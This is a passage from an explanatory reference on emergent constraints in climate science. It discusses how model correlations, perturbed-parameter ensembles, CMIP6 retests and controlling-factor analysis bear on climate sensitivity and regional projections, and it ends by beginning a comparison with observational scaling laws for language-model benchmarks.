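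All the versions share the same code, so apart from random weather, any difference between them comes from the 12 parameters. Two models from different centres may differ in hundreds of formulas, and it is hard to tell which of them matter. In the ECHAM5 ensemble, Klocke and colleagues attributed 44% of the variance in ECS to the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air, which they varied together with a second cloud parameter. The corresponding rate for deep clouds explained 64% of the variance in the error score but none in ECS.

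The disadvantage is that the versions cannot differ in any way that the shared formulas don't allow. Correlations are also very easy to find in such an ensemble. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, $X$ and $Y$ are both functions of the parameters that the investigator changed. With two independent parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that vary by equal amounts,

$$X = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2, \qquad Y = b_1\theta_1 + b_2\theta_2, \qquad \text{corr}(X,Y) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\sqrt{(a_1^2+a_2^2)(b_1^2+b_2^2)}}.$$

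If $X$ and $Y$ both depend only on $\theta_1$, they are perfectly correlated. If $X$ depends only on $\theta_1$ and $Y$ depends equally on both parameters, the correlation is still 0.71. In either case, $\theta_1$ might alter $X$ through one process and $Y$ through an entirely different one. A correlation by itself in a perturbed-parameter ensemble is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The ensemble is useful because an investigator can trace how each parameter acts.

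### A relationship that held in only one model

The ECHAM5 ensemble and CMIP3 had similar distributions of ECS and of error, and in both, the more sensitive models were those whose clouds changed the planet's radiation most as it warmed. Klocke and colleagues asked what would happen if someone found a constraint in the simple ECHAM5 ensemble and applied it to the more varied CMIP3. They compared this step to applying a constraint found in CMIP to the real world.

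They compared present-day cloud in the ten most sensitive and ten least sensitive versions and found a difference over tropical oceans, in places with sinking air and moderately stable conditions, which make up only about 5% of the tropics. The error in how much sunlight the clouds reflect there correlated with ECS at −0.53, so the versions that matched satellites best tended to warm more. Giving those versions more weight raised the average ECS from 3.41 to 3.76 °C and cut the standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.43 °C.

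In CMIP3, the same measure failed to separate sensitive models from insensitive ones, and the weighting left the distribution of ECS unchanged. This failure could not have been predicted from the ECHAM5 results. The region was physically reasonable, because low cloud over tropical oceans accounts for much of the disagreement about ECS, and the ensemble reproduced the observed link between this cloud and atmospheric stability. But Klocke and colleagues chose the measure after seeing which clouds differed, so it was fitted to one model's behaviour. They conclude that a statistical connection alone cannot justify weighting models.

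### The mixing index under test

Sherwood and colleagues' mixing index has been tested in the opposite direction, from CMIP to ensembles built from one model or one model family. Kamae, Shiogama and colleagues (2016), in *Lower-tropospheric mixing as a constraint on cloud feedback*, used an unusually varied ensemble that combines changes in parameters with changes in formulas. Shiogama, Watanabe and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Parameter Multi-Physics Ensemble (MPMPE)*, had built it by replacing parts of the Japanese model MIROC5 with their counterparts from the older MIROC3, which gave eight models, and then varying the parameters within each.

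ECS in this ensemble ran from about 2.1 to 10.4 °C. In about half of the groups, the mixing index tracked ECS well, as it should if mixing thins low cloud. In the rest it did not, because those groups also differed greatly in how warming affected thick, middle-level cloud over the equatorial ocean. Kamae and colleagues conclude that the observed index can constrain the low-cloud feedback but cannot account for the whole spread in ECS.

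Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.9 with the low-cloud feedback, and ECS depends on the sum of the low-cloud and middle-cloud feedbacks, which vary independently. If the standard deviation of the middle-cloud feedback is a quarter of the low-cloud feedback's, the index has a correlation of 0.87 with ECS. That correlation falls to 0.64 if the two standard deviations are equal and to 0.40 if the middle-cloud feedback's is twice as large, even though the mechanism linking the index to the low-cloud feedback is the same in all three cases.

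Wagman and Jackson (2018), in *A Test of Emergent Constraints on Cloud Feedback and Climate Sensitivity*, found almost the reverse. Their ensemble used a single model, version 3.1 of the Community Atmosphere Model, with parameter settings calibrated against observations. The small-scale mixing index $S$ and Fasullo and Trenberth's measure of humidity in the moist tropics both correlated positively with ECS. Each was associated with a different pattern of tropical cloud feedback, but neither pattern matched the cloud response that the original researchers had proposed. Someone who checked only the correlations with ECS would have counted them as support for both mechanisms.

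The large-scale index $D$ correlated with ECS only among model versions in which it exceeded a threshold. The combined index and a second humidity measure, for the dry subtropics, both narrowed and raised the estimate of ECS, but Wagman and Jackson warn that this could be spurious because the mechanisms are poorly understood. In the earlier decomposition, most of $S$'s correlation in CMIP5 came from outside the expected feedback. Together with Wagman and Jackson's result, this makes the proposed explanation for $S$ doubtful. Vial and colleagues (2016) note that direct experiments with models do not always reproduce the correlation between mixing and ECS.

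### What a failed test means

When a relationship from CMIP disappears in a perturbed-parameter ensemble, the constraint may be false, with a correlation that came from chance, tuning or shared code. But the ensemble, which uses only one model, may also vary too little in $X$ to show the relationship. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.7 in CMIP, and the versions of one model follow the same line with the same scatter, but the standard deviation of their $X$ is only a quarter as large. The correlation falls to about 0.24, which could easily be indistinguishable from zero with 50 versions.

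An investigator can often tell these apart by looking at $X$ and at each intermediate link. If $X$ hardly varies, the test is uninformative. If $X$ varies widely and the next quantity in the chain doesn't respond, that is evidence against the mechanism, at least in that model.

Kamae and colleagues' result doesn't fit either explanation well, because their ensemble contained a source of disagreement less prominent in CMIP. Sanderson and colleagues ask whether low cloud dominates the spread in CMIP5 because it is the most uncertain process, or because modellers have not explored the others enough. Other perturbed-parameter ensembles have also produced wide ranges of ECS from deep or middle-level cloud. If observations rule out the versions with extreme middle-level feedbacks, the mixing index could still be a good guide to ECS. An ECS of 10.4 °C is far above anything in CMIP, so some of those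 versions may well be unrealistic, but showing that requires independent evidence.

### Correcting X in every model

Hall and colleagues expect confirmed constraints to help modellers improve their models, by directing attention to the variables that matter most for projections. This gives another test. If the mechanism is real, correcting $X$ in every model should make their values of $Y$ converge. The expected size of the effect follows from the correlation $r$. When every model has the same $X$, the remaining standard deviation of $Y$ is

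$$\sigma_{\text{after}} = \sigma_{\text{before}}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

For the snow-albedo constraint, where $r^2$ was 0.92, the spread should shrink by about 72%. For a constraint with a correlation of 0.7, it should shrink by only 29%, which would be hard to detect if the models changed in other ways at the same time.

The modeller also has to correct the index $S$ by changing shallow mixing. $S$ depends on temperature and humidity at two heights, so changing something else could probably bring it into line with observations too. If ECS stayed the same after such a change, that would not be evidence against the mechanism.

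Climate modellers have in effect already run this test with the past century's warming. Sanderson and colleagues point out that modelling centres release a model only if it simulates that warming realistically, so the models now agree fairly well on it. They still disagree about ECS, because different combinations of heating and feedback can produce the same warming record.

For example, two models could both show 1 °C of past warming, with 0.6 watts per square metre of heat going into the ocean. In one, the net heating is 2.0 watts per square metre, so the other 1.4 escapes to space. In the other, pollution cancels more of the greenhouse heating, so the net heating is 1.5 and only 0.9 escapes. If doubled carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, their ECS values are 3.7/1.4 and 3.7/0.9, or 2.6 and 4.1 °C. Constraints based on warming since 1975 partly avoid this problem, because the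 global cooling effect of pollution was fairly steady over that period.

### When every model shares a simplification

Even a successful intervention cannot reveal a simplification that all the models share. Sanderson and colleagues' two ensembles of simple climates, described earlier, show how a mechanism can then be real in every model and still mislead. The single-layer version is the one-box equation behind Cox's constraint, with the heating written as $F$. The version with a deep ocean is

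$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T - \varepsilon\gamma(T - T_0), \qquad C_0\frac{dT_0}{dt} = \gamma(T - T_0).$$

Here $\lambda$ is again positive and is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming. $T_0$ and $C_0$ are the temperature and heat capacity of the deep ocean, $\gamma$ sets how fast heat reaches it, and $\varepsilon$ adjusts the effect of that exchange on the surface.

Raising $\lambda$ reduces the warming in both versions, as expected. In the single-layer ensemble, $\lambda$ predicts the warming after 140 and 280 years almost perfectly, but in the ensemble with a deep ocean the correlation is weak, because the warming by those dates also depends on how much heat the ocean has taken up.

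The heating in these experiments rises to about 7 watts per square metre by year 140 and then stays constant. If scientists measured $\lambda$ as exactly 1.2, the single-layer model would predict 7/1.2, or about 5.8 °C, of warming at year 280. If the real planet has a deep ocean with $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, solving the equations gives about 5.5 °C when $C_0$ is 50 watt-years per square metre per degree and about 4.3 °C when it is 250. The single-layer prediction is too high in both cases, even though the measurement was exact and the mechanism was real.

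Sanderson and colleagues also tried a version of Cox's variability measure as the predictor. It worked well in the single-layer ensemble, but with a deep ocean it had little or no correlation with warming at year 280. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a deep ocean matters little to Cox's constraint, because his $Y$ was the final equilibrium warming. Unlike the temperature at a particular date, equilibrium warming doesn't depend on how fast the ocean takes up heat.

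Some constraints are more vulnerable to such errors than others. Warming after 70 years predicted warming after 140 years in both ensembles, because the heating rose steadily and the second period extended the first. Sanderson and colleagues argue that the more the change behind $X$ differs from the change behind $Y$, the more a constraint depends on the models' shared assumptions. Using a seasonal cycle or random fluctuations to predict a century of warming is riskier in this respect than extending a trend.

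Tropical carbon may be a real example. Many CMIP5 models use similar formulas for how soil releases carbon as it warms. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth explains most of the differences in their stored carbon, but it does not reproduce observed soil carbon. The strong CMIP5 relationship between yearly carbon dioxide growth and long-term carbon loss could therefore amount to calibrating one simple soil model. Sanderson and colleagues describe a multi-model ensemble like this as a perturbed-parameter ensemble "in disguise". CMIP5 models represent the boundary layer in many different ways, though, so the mixing constraint is less likely to come from a single shared formula.

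Sanderson and colleagues admit that one can always imagine a more complete model, so a general worry about missing processes would count against every constraint equally. This objection is much stronger when someone can name the simplification and say how it would alter the relationship, as with the soil formulas. Modellers can then add the missing process and see whether the relationship still holds.

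### Inferring causes without new simulations

Interventions are expensive, so some researchers look for causal structure in output that already exists. Causal-discovery algorithms start from a set of variables and test which pairs remain related after accounting for the others. For three variables, the basic tool is the partial correlation between $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$:

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

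Suppose mixing has a correlation of 0.8 with the loss of low cloud, and cloud loss has a correlation of 0.75 with ECS. In a simple chain from mixing to cloud loss to ECS, the correlation between mixing and ECS would be 0.60. Their partial correlation, controlling for cloud loss, would then be zero, because mixing adds no information about ECS once we know the cloud loss. If the correlation between mixing and ECS were 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.38, which would suggest another route between them.

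With 30 models, however, the 95% margin of error on a partial correlation near zero is also about 0.38, so a CMIP ensemble could barely detect that extra route. A single model's daily or monthly output provides far more data points. Time series also help establish direction, since causes come before their effects, whereas a partial correlation of zero would also occur if cloud loss influenced both mixing and ECS.

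These algorithms usually assume that the data include every important common cause. They also assume that no two effects cancel exactly, but two nearly did in CMIP6, where differences in random heating hid the dependence of Cox's measure on ECS. A network of links estimated from today's climate may not hold in a warmer one, and it may not explain why the models' values of $Y$ differ.

Such networks could still reveal errors that ordinary comparisons miss. Nowack and co-authors argued in 2020 that simple scores of historical performance can overlook biases that offset each other, and a model that gets the right average for the wrong reasons might have the wrong links between its processes. In their 2025 article, Nowack and Watson-Parris still list causal discovery as a direction for future work.

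Controlling-factor analysis uses historical data to learn how a variable such as cloud depends on its surroundings. Researchers can fit the relationship to a model's simulated past and check whether it predicts the same model's simulated future. This directly tests whether the relationship holds as the climate warms, which a network of present-day links cannot do. But the futures in the test are simulated, so it would miss any simplification that all the models share.

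## Testing on new models and deciding how far to trust the result

If checking a mechanism is worth the effort, constraints with a checked mechanism should hold up better than others in a new generation of models. CMIP6 provides a test of this, but only on a handful of cases.

### The credible cloud constraints in CMIP6

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, recalculated 11 published constraints on ECS, none of them derived from CMIP6 models, in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. They tested three of the four constraints that Caldwell and colleagues had judged credible, but not the fourth, Brient Shal. The correlations below are absolute values calculated from the published $R^2$, and the ECS estimates are 66% ranges in °C.

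| Constraint | Correlation in CMIP5 | Correlation in CMIP6 | ECS using CMIP5 | ECS using CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai | 0.22 | 0.79 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |
| Brient Alb | 0.62 | 0.35 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Sherwood D | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 3.77 ± 1.06 |

Only the Zhai constraint, which uses the seasonal response of low cloud cover, performed well in CMIP6. Its correlation was about 0.62 with the CMIP5 models from the original study, but adding 11 more CMIP5 models cut it to 0.22. In CMIP6 it rose to 0.79, the strongest correlation of all 11 constraints. Schlund and colleagues attribute the weak CMIP5 result to the choice of models and call the strong CMIP6 result surprising.

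Brient Alb is no longer much use in CMIP6, although it still passes a conventional significance test (p = 0.036). Its predictor explains 12% of the variance in ECS (r = 0.35), so even a perfect measurement of it would shrink the spread by only 6%. The best estimate also rose by 0.6 °C, although the observations were the same. Zhai and Brient Alb share a physical mechanism, so the mechanism alone cannot explain why Zhai's correlation strengthened and Brient Alb's weakened. The difference may come from what they measure, since Brient Alb uses cloud brightness and removes the seasonal cycle.

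There is almost no sign that the earlier verdicts on credibility predicted which constraints would survive in CMIP6. Two of the three credible constraints pass the significance test, compared with three of the other eight. If three of the 11 were picked at random, at least two would pass 42% of the time. Some individual results contradict those verdicts. Caldwell and colleagues had rejected Sherwood's small-scale index $S$, but its correlation barely changed (0.36 in CMIP5 and 0.35 in CMIP6), while the credible index $D$ lost most of its correlation. Volodin's cloud-cover constraint, which still has no accepted explanation, had the second-strongest correlation in CMIP6, at 0.42.

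There are two reasons not to blame the mechanisms for this. First, the decomposition behind the verdicts only checked that a correlation came from the right feedback, without tracing the mechanism link by link. Second, ECS is hard to constrain because the clouds behind the disagreement between models can differ from one ensemble to the next. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, most of the disagreement about cloud feedback came from subtropical regions of sinking air. According to Zelinka and co-authors, cited by Schlund and colleagues, the high sensitivity of some CMIP6 models is partly due to clouds over the Southern Ocean. A predictor tied to subtropical cloud could track that cloud as well as before and still lose its correlation with ECS, much as the mixing index did in half of Kamae and colleagues' ensemble.

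Testing a constraint on ECS in new models jointly tests the claims that $X$ is linked to a particular feedback and that this feedback dominates the differences in ECS. Schlund and colleagues conclude, much as Qu and colleagues did, that researchers should treat such constraints as constraints on the feedback they target. They also suggest that the CMIP5 results may have been overconfident, because simpler models leave out processes that matter in the real climate.

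### Two mechanisms traced in more detail

The snow-albedo constraint has the best-understood mechanism and a much narrower target. The relationship held in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, but Thackeray and colleagues also found that the strength of the feedback still varied widely across the CMIP6 models. This spread is disappointing for model development because researchers had already identified which parts of the models were responsible, although they published that work too late to influence CMIP5. The spread also means that the constraint can still narrow the range.

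A constraint on winter winds over North America had the opposite result when Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021) retested it in CMIP6 in *Emergent constraints on the large scale atmospheric circulation and regional hydroclimate*. Its $X$ is the size of the stationary waves, the fixed north-south meanders in the westerly winds, over the eastern Pacific and southern United States. Its $Y$ is the change in the north-south wind over the interior southwest. The proposed mechanism is that warming strengthens the high-altitude subtropical westerlies, which lengthens the waves that can persist over the Pacific and so shifts the winds downstream. Models with larger waves should therefore show a larger shift. Earlier researchers had supported this mechanism with a simplified wave model and with experiments that altered a single climate model.

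The relationship had a similar slope in CMIP6, but it explained only 9–15% of the variance in $Y$, down from about 30%, because the models had improved. Several CMIP5 models had waves that were far too large, but their successors did not. With less variation in $X$, the constraint could no longer make the projected range much narrower than the range of the models themselves.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, even though it makes the constraint less useful. The improvements served as the test described earlier, in which modellers correct $X$ and see whether the values of $Y$ converge. The spread in $Y$ shrank, and the average projected wind change became smaller, as the CMIP5 constraint had implied. Hall and colleagues had anticipated that successful constraints might disappear like this. A weaker correlation in a new ensemble therefore does not always mean the constraint has failed,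 and investigators should compare the slopes and the spread in $X$ before concluding that it has.

### A relationship that survived without a mechanism

The Southern Hemisphere jet stream is a band of strong westerly wind that most models project will move towards the pole. In winter, it moves further in models where it starts closer to the equator. Kidston and Gerber found a relationship of this kind in CMIP3 in 2010, and it has since appeared in CMIP5 and CMIP6. Simpson and colleagues found that the winter relationship explained about 61% of the variance in CMIP5 and 25% in CMIP6, with a consistent slope. The line fitted to CMIP5 could have predicted about 32% of the variance in CMIP6.

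The real jet lies near the poleward end of the models' range, so the constraint, taken at face value, cuts the shift expected by the end of the century under very high emissions from 1.8° of latitude to about 0.4°. But nobody could say why the relationship existed. The original explanation linked it to how long the jet's natural fluctuations last, but models differ in that duration mainly in summer, while the relationship is strongest in winter. Curtis (2020) revisited the relationship in CMIP6 and called understanding its mechanism a prerequisite for developing it further.

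In *Revisiting the wintertime emergent constraint of the southern hemispheric midlatitude jet response*, Breul, Ceppi and Shepherd (2023) then found a problem that no test on new models had revealed. Across 39 CMIP6 models, the correlation between the jet's latitude and its shift was −0.76 with the wind averaged around the whole hemisphere. When they split the hemisphere in two, the relationship was absent from the half containing the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and in the Pacific half it depended on a few outlying models.

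The proposed explanation is mostly geometric. The Indo-Atlantic half has a single jet on 79% of winter days, while the Pacific half has two jets on 57%. Averaging them all produces a single peak that does not correspond to any actual jet. If the Pacific jet nearer the pole is stronger in one model than in another, the averaged peak lies closer to the pole in that model, even if every jet is in the same place in both.

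Breul and colleagues built a toy model with one bell-shaped jet in the Indo-Atlantic half and two in the Pacific half. They varied the strengths of the Pacific jets at random, then applied the same change to every version. The Indo-Atlantic jet strengthened and moved 1° towards the pole, the Pacific jet nearer the equator moved 2°, and the one nearer the pole strengthened. The emergent relationship appeared even though the change was the same in every version.

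Two extreme versions show how this happens. With the parameter values used, a strong Pacific jet near the equator and a weak one near the pole put the averaged peak at about 44.5° S, and the change in climate moves it 2.5°. With the strengths reversed, the peak starts at about 51.4° S and moves only 0.6°. The wind changes in nearly the same way in both versions, but it moves the peak further when the peak starts closer to the equator.

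Breul and colleagues call this an example of the Yule–Simpson effect, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are separated. They conclude that the constraint cannot narrow the range of future wind changes. A toy model doesn't prove that this is the whole explanation. The constraint might also still predict the averaged latitude correctly, since the real Pacific has two jets too. But someone planning for stronger storms in Chile or New Zealand needs to know how the winds will change, and the averaged latitude is a poor guide to that.

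This is the best argument in the group for requiring a mechanism. Three generations of models reproduced the relationship, and it was not due to chance. A fourth would probably have reproduced it too, without revealing the problem.

### Few cases and related models

The two constraints with well-traced mechanisms, snow and wind, both kept their relationships in CMIP6, while the three credible cloud constraints had mixed results. This would be expected if detailed verification helps and a statistical screen adds little, but five cases are too few to establish that. The snow and wind constraints also have narrower targets, one feedback and one regional wind, whereas the cloud constraints predict ECS. This difference might explain why the snow and wind relationships held just as well as better mechanisms could.

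CMIP6 is also only a partly independent test, because many of its models descend from CMIP5 models. Simpson and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing 22 CMIP6 models with their direct predecessors. Neither the projected jet shift nor the projected wind change over North America correlated significantly between a model and its predecessor, though the present-day size of the waves did carry over to some extent. Simpson and colleagues therefore treat CMIP6 as at least a partial test for these constraints. The same comparison is worth making for any other constraint, because inherited code could affect clouds, for example, much more than it affects winds.

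### Learning the relationship from past data

Nowack and Watson-Parris think a plausible mechanism is not enough to justify trusting a constraint, because one is too easy to supply in a system where almost everything affects everything else. They would still ask for a mechanism, but would also require the constraint to make good predictions on data not used to fit it, as machine-learning researchers require of any model.

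The method they favour is controlling factor analysis. It starts with the quantity of interest, such as the effect of clouds on the planet's radiation, and a few features of the environment that control it. In 2021, Ceppi and Nowack applied it to cloud feedback, mainly using surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere. If $C$ is the radiative effect of the clouds at one place and $X_i$ are the controlling factors, the basic equation is

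$$\Delta C \approx \sum_i \theta_i\,\Delta X_i.$$

Each sensitivity $\theta_i$ is the change in $C$ when one factor changes by one unit and the others stay the same. The low-cloud equation discussed earlier, with its terms for sea temperature and inversion strength, has the same form.

The next step is to estimate the sensitivities from month-to-month variations in the recent past. Cloud at one place depends on conditions over a wide area around it, so there may be hundreds of factors, and temperatures at neighbouring points rise and fall together. Ordinary regression would divide the effect among them erratically. Ridge regression deals with this by choosing the sensitivities that minimize

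$$\sum_t \Big(C_t - \sum_i \theta_i X_{i,t}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where $t$ labels the months. The first sum is the usual squared error, and the second penalizes large sensitivities. Researchers choose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, by fitting the equation to some of the historical data and checking its predictions on the rest.

They then test whether the relationship still holds as the climate changes. They take the sensitivities learned from one climate model's simulated past, multiply them by the changes in the factors in that model's simulated future, and compare the result with the cloud feedback the model produces. Suppose that at one place $C$ rises by 1.5 watts per square metre for each degree of sea warming and falls by 1.0 for each degree of inversion strength. If each degree of global warming warms the local sea by 0.8 °C and strengthens the inversion by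 0.3 °C, the predicted feedback is 1.5 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.3, or 0.9 watts per square metre. The prediction is accurate if the model's own feedback there is 0.95, but much too high if it is 0.2. Repeating this for dozens of models gives a typical prediction error.

Finally, satellite and weather records replace the simulated records of the past. If the real sensitivities in the invented example were 2.0 and −1.2, the same changes in the factors would give a feedback of 1.24. Adding the typical error from the previous step gives a range. Ceppi and Nowack estimated a global cloud feedback of 0.43 ± 0.35 watts per square metre per degree, with 90% confidence, so clouds almost certainly amplify warming.

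This procedure avoids some of the weaknesses of an emergent constraint. Each model contributes hundreds of months of data, rather than the single data point it contributes to an emergent constraint. The fit also doesn't use the future response, so nobody can select a predictor just because it correlates with $Y$. A researcher could still try many sets of factors and keep the one that best predicts the simulated futures, which would bring back part of this selection problem.

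### Where the method still needs physics and models

The choice of factors depends on physical reasoning. Sea temperature affects cloud, but cloud also shades the sea, so a month with little cloud can warm the water. In a regression that left this out, some of the cloud's effect on temperature would be counted as temperature's effect on cloud. Nowack and Watson-Parris discuss such confounding and nonlinear relationships as among the main difficulties, using the effect of pollution particles on clouds as their example.

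Extending the relationship beyond past conditions also requires a physical mechanism. A few decades of observations contain only small variations in global temperature, while the projection may involve several degrees of warming. Models can show that the relationship stays stable over that range in simulations, but we need a mechanism to have reason to think that the same processes will control the clouds in the real atmosphere.

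The models provide both the simulated futures for the test and the changes in the controlling factors, which nobody can observe in advance. In the invented example, if another model's inversion strengthened by 0.6 °C instead of 0.3 °C, the observed sensitivities would give a feedback of 0.88 instead of 1.24. If this change were wrong in every model, the estimate would be wrong however well the satellites measured the sensitivities.

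A mechanism gives a reason to expect a relationship to last, and a predictive test on simulated futures shows whether it lasts in the models. An emergent constraint that has a mechanism and passes the test would therefore be stronger than one with either alone.

Such tests can also compare whole methods. In *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) ran a blind trial of five methods that use observations to adjust projections. They took 125 CMIP6 simulations, removed the models' names and gave five research groups only the data for 1860 to 2014. Each group treated these data as real observations and used them to adjust CMIP5-era projections of Europe's climate in 2041–2060. O'Reilly and colleagues then compared the adjusted projections with the withheld simulation data for those years.

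The adjustments generally made the temperature projections more accurate, especially in summer, but did not improve the projections of rain and snow. One method made the summer temperature projections for the Mediterranean worse. Both before and after adjustment, the errors in the summer projections were larger than the stated uncertainty implied. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the trial imitates some of the differences between models and the real world, because CMIP6 represents several processes better and includes models that warm more than any in CMIP5. However, the trial still uses simulated climates, and several of the CMIP6 models are direct successors of CMIP5 models.

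### Using a constraint before anyone has confirmed it

Confirming a constraint can take years, and governments have to plan for climate change in the meantime. Hall and colleagues argue that ignoring a partly confirmed constraint would leave out important evidence. They would allow its use if the result comes with a statement of likelihood reflecting how far the constraint has been confirmed.

Their example is the projection of Arctic sea ice in the IPCC's 2013 report. Most CMIP3 models had lost September ice more slowly than observed. In both CMIP3 and CMIP5, the year the ice first disappeared was correlated with features of the present ice. The IPCC used four of these features: average extent, volume, the size of the seasonal cycle and the recent trend. The CMIP5 models as a group were biased in all four, and the correlations mostly pointed to an earlier loss of ice.

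The authors selected the models that were most realistic in the four respects. They concluded from these models that a nearly ice-free September was "likely" before the middle of the century under a very-high-emissions scenario. That was about two decades earlier than the average of all CMIP5 models.

Nobody had verified the mechanisms, which Hall and colleagues call plausible but unanalysed. They add that the four predictors are probably connected and that there was no objective way to combine them. They still defend the decision, partly because waiting for a full analysis could have made the loss of ice seem less urgent than it was. That argument is weak by itself, because a false constraint would have made the loss seem too urgent. Their better argument is that the average of all the models was not neutral, because it gave full weight to models with known errors that probably affected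 the answer.

Hall and colleagues do not give a formula for turning partial confirmation into a likelihood. One simple approach is to mix the constrained and unconstrained projections:

$$P = q\,P_{\text{constrained}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{all models}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the relationship holds in the real world. Suppose that 35% of all the models lose the ice before 2050, and that the constraint would raise this to 85% if it were certainly valid. (Both figures are invented.) With $q = 0.5$, the probability is 60%. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, which would require $q$ to be at least 0.62. The choice of $q$ is a judgement, but writing it down lets other people see how much the conclusion depends on it.

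The published uncertainty range of a constraint usually leaves out the chance that the relationship doesn't hold in the real world. Simpson and colleagues account carefully for natural variability, measurement error, uncertainty in the fitted line and other differences between models, but they acknowledge that their ranges still assume the real world behaves like another model. Their estimate of a roughly 83% chance that the jet will shift by less than the model average therefore depends on a relationship that Breul and colleagues later questioned.

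### When two constraints disagree

Hall and colleagues would treat two conflicting constraints on the same $Y$ as unconfirmed instead of averaging them. Two studies of winter rain in California produced such a conflict. A 2016 study of stationary waves implied that rain on the west coast would increase by less than the CMIP5 average, because models with realistic waves showed a smaller increase. A year later, Allen and Luptowitz argued for a larger increase than average, because models with a realistic link between El Niño and Californian rain projected more rain.

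Simpson and colleagues found that neither constraint was effective. The west-coast part of the wave relationship depended on six CMIP5 models with very large waves, and disappeared without them. Allen and Luptowitz had calculated the El Niño link from each model's simulated future. When the link was calculated from 1948 to 2014, the period scientists can observe, it had no significant correlation with the future change in rain in either generation of models. The real link was also poorly known, since its correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51. Averaging the two projections would have combined two unreliable numbers.

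Averaging can also mislead when both relationships are sound but involve different feedbacks, which is why Hall and colleagues would have each constraint predict its own feedback. Suppose the average model has $F = 3.6$ and $\lambda = -1.2$, which gives an ECS of 3.0 °C. One constraint implies that the real low-cloud feedback is 0.3 above the models' average, which by itself gives an ECS of 3.6/0.9, or 4.0 °C. Another implies that the snow and ice feedback is exactly average, which by itself gives 3.0 °C. Averaging the two estimates gives 3.5 °C. But the two findings do not conflict, and putting both into the formula gives 4.0 °C.

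### Grades of evidence and what they permit

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published scale. Each grade applies to one $Y$, so a constraint may get a high grade for a regional cloud feedback and a low one for ECS. Grades can also fall, as the Cox constraint's did when an assumption behind its derivation failed in CMIP6.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
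| Correlation only | A strong correlation in one ensemble | Errors in cloud height and thickness as a predictor of ECS | Look for a mechanism; leave the projection unchanged |
| Replicated but unexplained | Also appears in new models, but has no accepted mechanism | Southern Hemisphere jet | Report it beside the full range of the models |
| Plausible and partly checked | A physical explanation with some supporting evidence | Arctic sea ice | Adjust the projection, with a likelihood that allows for the relationship being false |
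| Verified and replicated | Researchers have traced the mechanism, and new models have a similar slope | Stationary waves and North American winds | Narrow the projection of that process, if the models still differ enough in $X$ |
| Derived, verified and replicated | Theory also predicts the slope | Snow-albedo feedback | Use it as the main estimate of that feedback, with an allowance for errors that all the models share |

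## What a mechanism linking benchmark scores to capability would have to say

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a language model's score is the share it gets right. People mainly want to know whether the model can do mathematics beyond these problems, because that determines whether they can rely on it for their own. This ability is a latent capability, which people cannot observe directly and must infer from scores.

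Inferring capability from benchmark scores relies on a correlation across models, much as an emergent constraint does. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based a forecasting method on this pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They do not compare their method with emergent constraints, so that comparison is this report's own.

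### How an observational scaling law works

An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers usually fit such a law to one family of models at a time, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because the same compute yields more performance in some families than in others. But a family typically has only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues wanted a law that would cover many families and require no new training. They hypothesized that performance depends on a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those capabilities.

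They first reduced many scores to a few numbers. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, followed by the combination that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. The first component carried nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. If $B_{i,m}$ is the result of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, and $S_m$ is the list of its component values, then

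$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m,$$

where $\gamma_i$ contains the weights for that benchmark. Next, they related the components to training compute $C_m$ within each family $f$:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

For the first component, this straight line fitted well in each family, with $R^2$ above 0.9. Finally, they related the components to accuracy on some other task, $Y_m$:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

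The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that stays between 0 and 1, as an accuracy must.

In an invented example with one component and logarithms to base 10, families A and B both have $\theta = 1$, but $\nu$ is −21 for A and −20.5 for B. The target task has $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = -3$. After $10^{22}$ training operations, A's model has $S = 1$ and a predicted accuracy of 27%, while B's has $S = 1.5$ and a predicted accuracy of 50%. A would need about 3.2 times as much compute to match B. Accuracy follows a different curve for each family when plotted against compute, but a single law can cover both families when accuracy is plotted against $S$.

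A forecast needs only the first and last of these steps, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is not public. In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models with the least compute and predicted the performance of the other 30. The tasks included some that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that performance seemed to jump once models became large enough. (This sense is unrelated to emergent constraints.) The components predicted these jumps much better than compute did. In a separate test, the method predicted GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks from those of weaker models.

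### How the parts correspond

| Role | Emergent constraint | Observational scaling law |
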